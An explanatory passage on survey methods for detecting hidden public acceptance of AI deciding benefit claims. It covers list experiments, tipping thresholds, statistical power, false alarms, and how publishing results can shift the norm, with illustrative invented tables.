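| Indicator | How to measure it | Possible sign of a coming shift | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private–public gap | A list or crosswise estimate minus the direct answer | Private acceptance rises while professed acceptance doesn't | It can stay large for years |
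| Error in guesses | The average guess about private acceptance minus the private estimate | Guesses that were far too low begin to rise | Its accuracy depends on the private estimate |
| Willingness to speak | Whether people would speak openly if a given share of residents did | More people would join when few others have | Answers are hypothetical |

The willingness question comes closest to measuring thresholds. A researcher might ask, "If 20 in every 100 people in your town had said publicly that AI should decide these claims, would you say so publicly too?" and repeat it with other numbers. These are invented answers from two yearly surveys:

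| Share already speaking | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would speak, first year | 5% | 13% | 19% | 31% | 44% | 55% | 60% |
| Would speak, second year | 5% | 13% | 21% | 31% | 44% | 55% | 60% |

In the first year, 5% of the town speak unprompted, their example brings the total to about 9%, and the total stops growing at about 18%. In the second year, the share of people who would join once a fifth of the town had spoken is 2 points higher, so the total reaches 60% instead of stopping at about 18%.

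A survey of 2,000 people each year couldn't reliably detect a change between 19% and 21%, because the difference has a margin of error of about 2.5 points. An 80% chance of detecting it would require about 6,300 people a year. The smaller survey could still be useful for showing that the town is close to a point where small differences matter, although that wouldn't mean a shift will happen.

Another problem with the question is that respondents reveal that they accept AI decisions by saying they would speak up for them if others did. A respondent who is hiding this view may therefore say no at every level. Granovetter adds that thresholds are hard to measure before people act, and that the same person has different thresholds in different situations.

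Measuring behaviour would give better evidence. Researchers could tell one random group that 12% of people in a real town had signed a public statement supporting AI decisions, and tell another group that 35% had done so in a second real town. Both figures would have to be true. The researchers would then invite everyone to sign under their own name. If the group told the larger figure signed more often, the difference would show how strongly people respond to visible support.

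It would also help to repeat the choice experiment from the combined survey, in which some participants know that others will see whether they pick an AI decision. If being seen deters fewer people each year, the penalty for speaking up has probably fallen. In Andreoni and colleagues' framework, a lower penalty reduces the tipping threshold, even if private opinion hasn't changed.

### False alarms and real changes of mind

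A large gap that never closes is one kind of false alarm, and chance produces others. Suppose a researcher looks for a rise in private acceptance in 10 separate occupations and accepts a 2.5% risk of a false positive in each. Even if nothing has changed, there is a 22% chance that at least one occupation will seem to show a rise.

Changes in the quality of answers can also look like changes in opinion. If true support stays at 5% but the share of people who pick numbers at random increases from 10% to 20%, a standard list estimate rises from 9.5% to 14%. A growing share of AI agents in an online panel could have a similar effect. Tracking surveys therefore need lists of equal length, known-answer items in every wave and the same recruitment method throughout.

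A sudden change in the polls may also reflect a real change in private opinion. *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* mentions how quickly handshaking became inappropriate after the outbreak of COVID-19. People had a new reason to avoid handshakes, not a secret objection they had held for years. Opinion about AI deciding benefit claims could change just as fast if the systems became clearly better than caseworkers, or if one wrongly cut off thousands of people's benefits.

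Polls alone can't separate this from people revealing a view they already held:

| What happens | Private acceptance, before and after | Professed acceptance, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| People stop hiding their view | 60% and 60% | 30% and 60% |
| People change their minds | 30% and 60% | 30% and 60% |

A real change of mind and a new willingness to voice old doubts differ only in what people privately accepted before the shift, and nobody can measure that afterwards. Asking people what they used to think wouldn't solve the problem, since those who have changed their minds may not remember or admit it. The rise in the Swiss preference for human-only decisions is an example. A real change of mind is a simple explanation, because generative AI had just become widely known, but some people may have felt freer to express doubts they already had. An estimate of private attitudes from 2022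 would have helped to distinguish the two.

List experiments are more useful for explaining an abrupt shift afterwards than for warning of one. A standard list experiment with 2,000 people is too imprecise to track yearly changes, but it can easily distinguish a view held by 30% of people from one held by 60%. A practical programme would ask people every year for their own view and their guess about other people's views, and run one large indirect survey every few years. If the polls then moved abruptly, researchers could estimate how much of the new opinion people had already held privately.

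### When publishing the gap moves the norm

Announcing that many people privately accept AI decisions changes what residents believe about each other, and therefore how many are willing to say what they think. In the laboratory experiment, when the tipping threshold was 43%, none of the six baseline groups changed, but five of six groups did after a poll of their preferences. The Saudi study of women's work also found that correcting men's beliefs about one another changed their behavior.

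The effect of publishing a survey depends on the kind of figure it reports. Andreoni and colleagues found that faster feedback about others' choices reduced attempts at change compared with the baseline, probably because people learned sooner that most others were still conforming. An ordinary poll could have the same effect. If a newspaper reports every month that only 30% of the town accepts AI decisions, it may strengthen the belief that few people accept them, which keeps the other 30% who do from saying so.

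Publishing survey results can also discourage people who overestimated support for their view. Galdikiene, Jaraite and Kajackaite (2026), in *Pluralistic ignorance and climate policies*, asked 1,587 American Democrats and Republicans to guess how many registered voters supported a carbon tax, then told some of them the true figure. All participants decided how to split $10 between themselves and a group that campaigns for climate policies, and stated the smallest payment they would accept to join a video discussion about climate policy.

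Seeing the true figure reduced donations among people who had guessed too high but made no difference among those who had guessed too low. Galdikiene and colleagues suggest that people find it easier to cut back on something costly than to do more of it, and that they don't want to pay more than their share when others care less than expected.

But the information made participants willing to join the discussion for a smaller payment and had no detectable effect on their own stated support for climate policies. This fits the threshold models, in which people can become more willing to speak without changing their views. The result may not extend to speaking in front of opponents, though, because the discussion partner would belong to the participant's own party.

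An inaccurate figure could move opinion too. If careless answers inflated a list estimate, residents would think a rare view was much more common than it is. Some might then express support to fit in, and the next poll would seem to confirm the mistake. Companies that sell AI decision systems have an interest in reporting that the public secretly accepts them, and campaigners against the systems in reporting that the public secretly rejects them. Anyone who publishes a private–public gap should include its margin of error and the results of the known-answer items.

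Publication also makes forecasts hard to judge. If researchers announce that hidden support is about to emerge and it does, the announcement may have caused the change. If officials respond to a forecast by dropping the proposal, a correct warning may look wrong. Researchers could avoid some of this by depositing a dated prediction of how far professed acceptance will move and by when, and keeping it sealed until the period is over.

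Researchers could also release the survey's results in a random half of the towns it covers. If open support rose equally in both halves, publication probably wasn't the cause, unless the news had spread between towns. If it rose only where residents had seen the results, publishing them would have helped cause the shift the survey was meant to predict.
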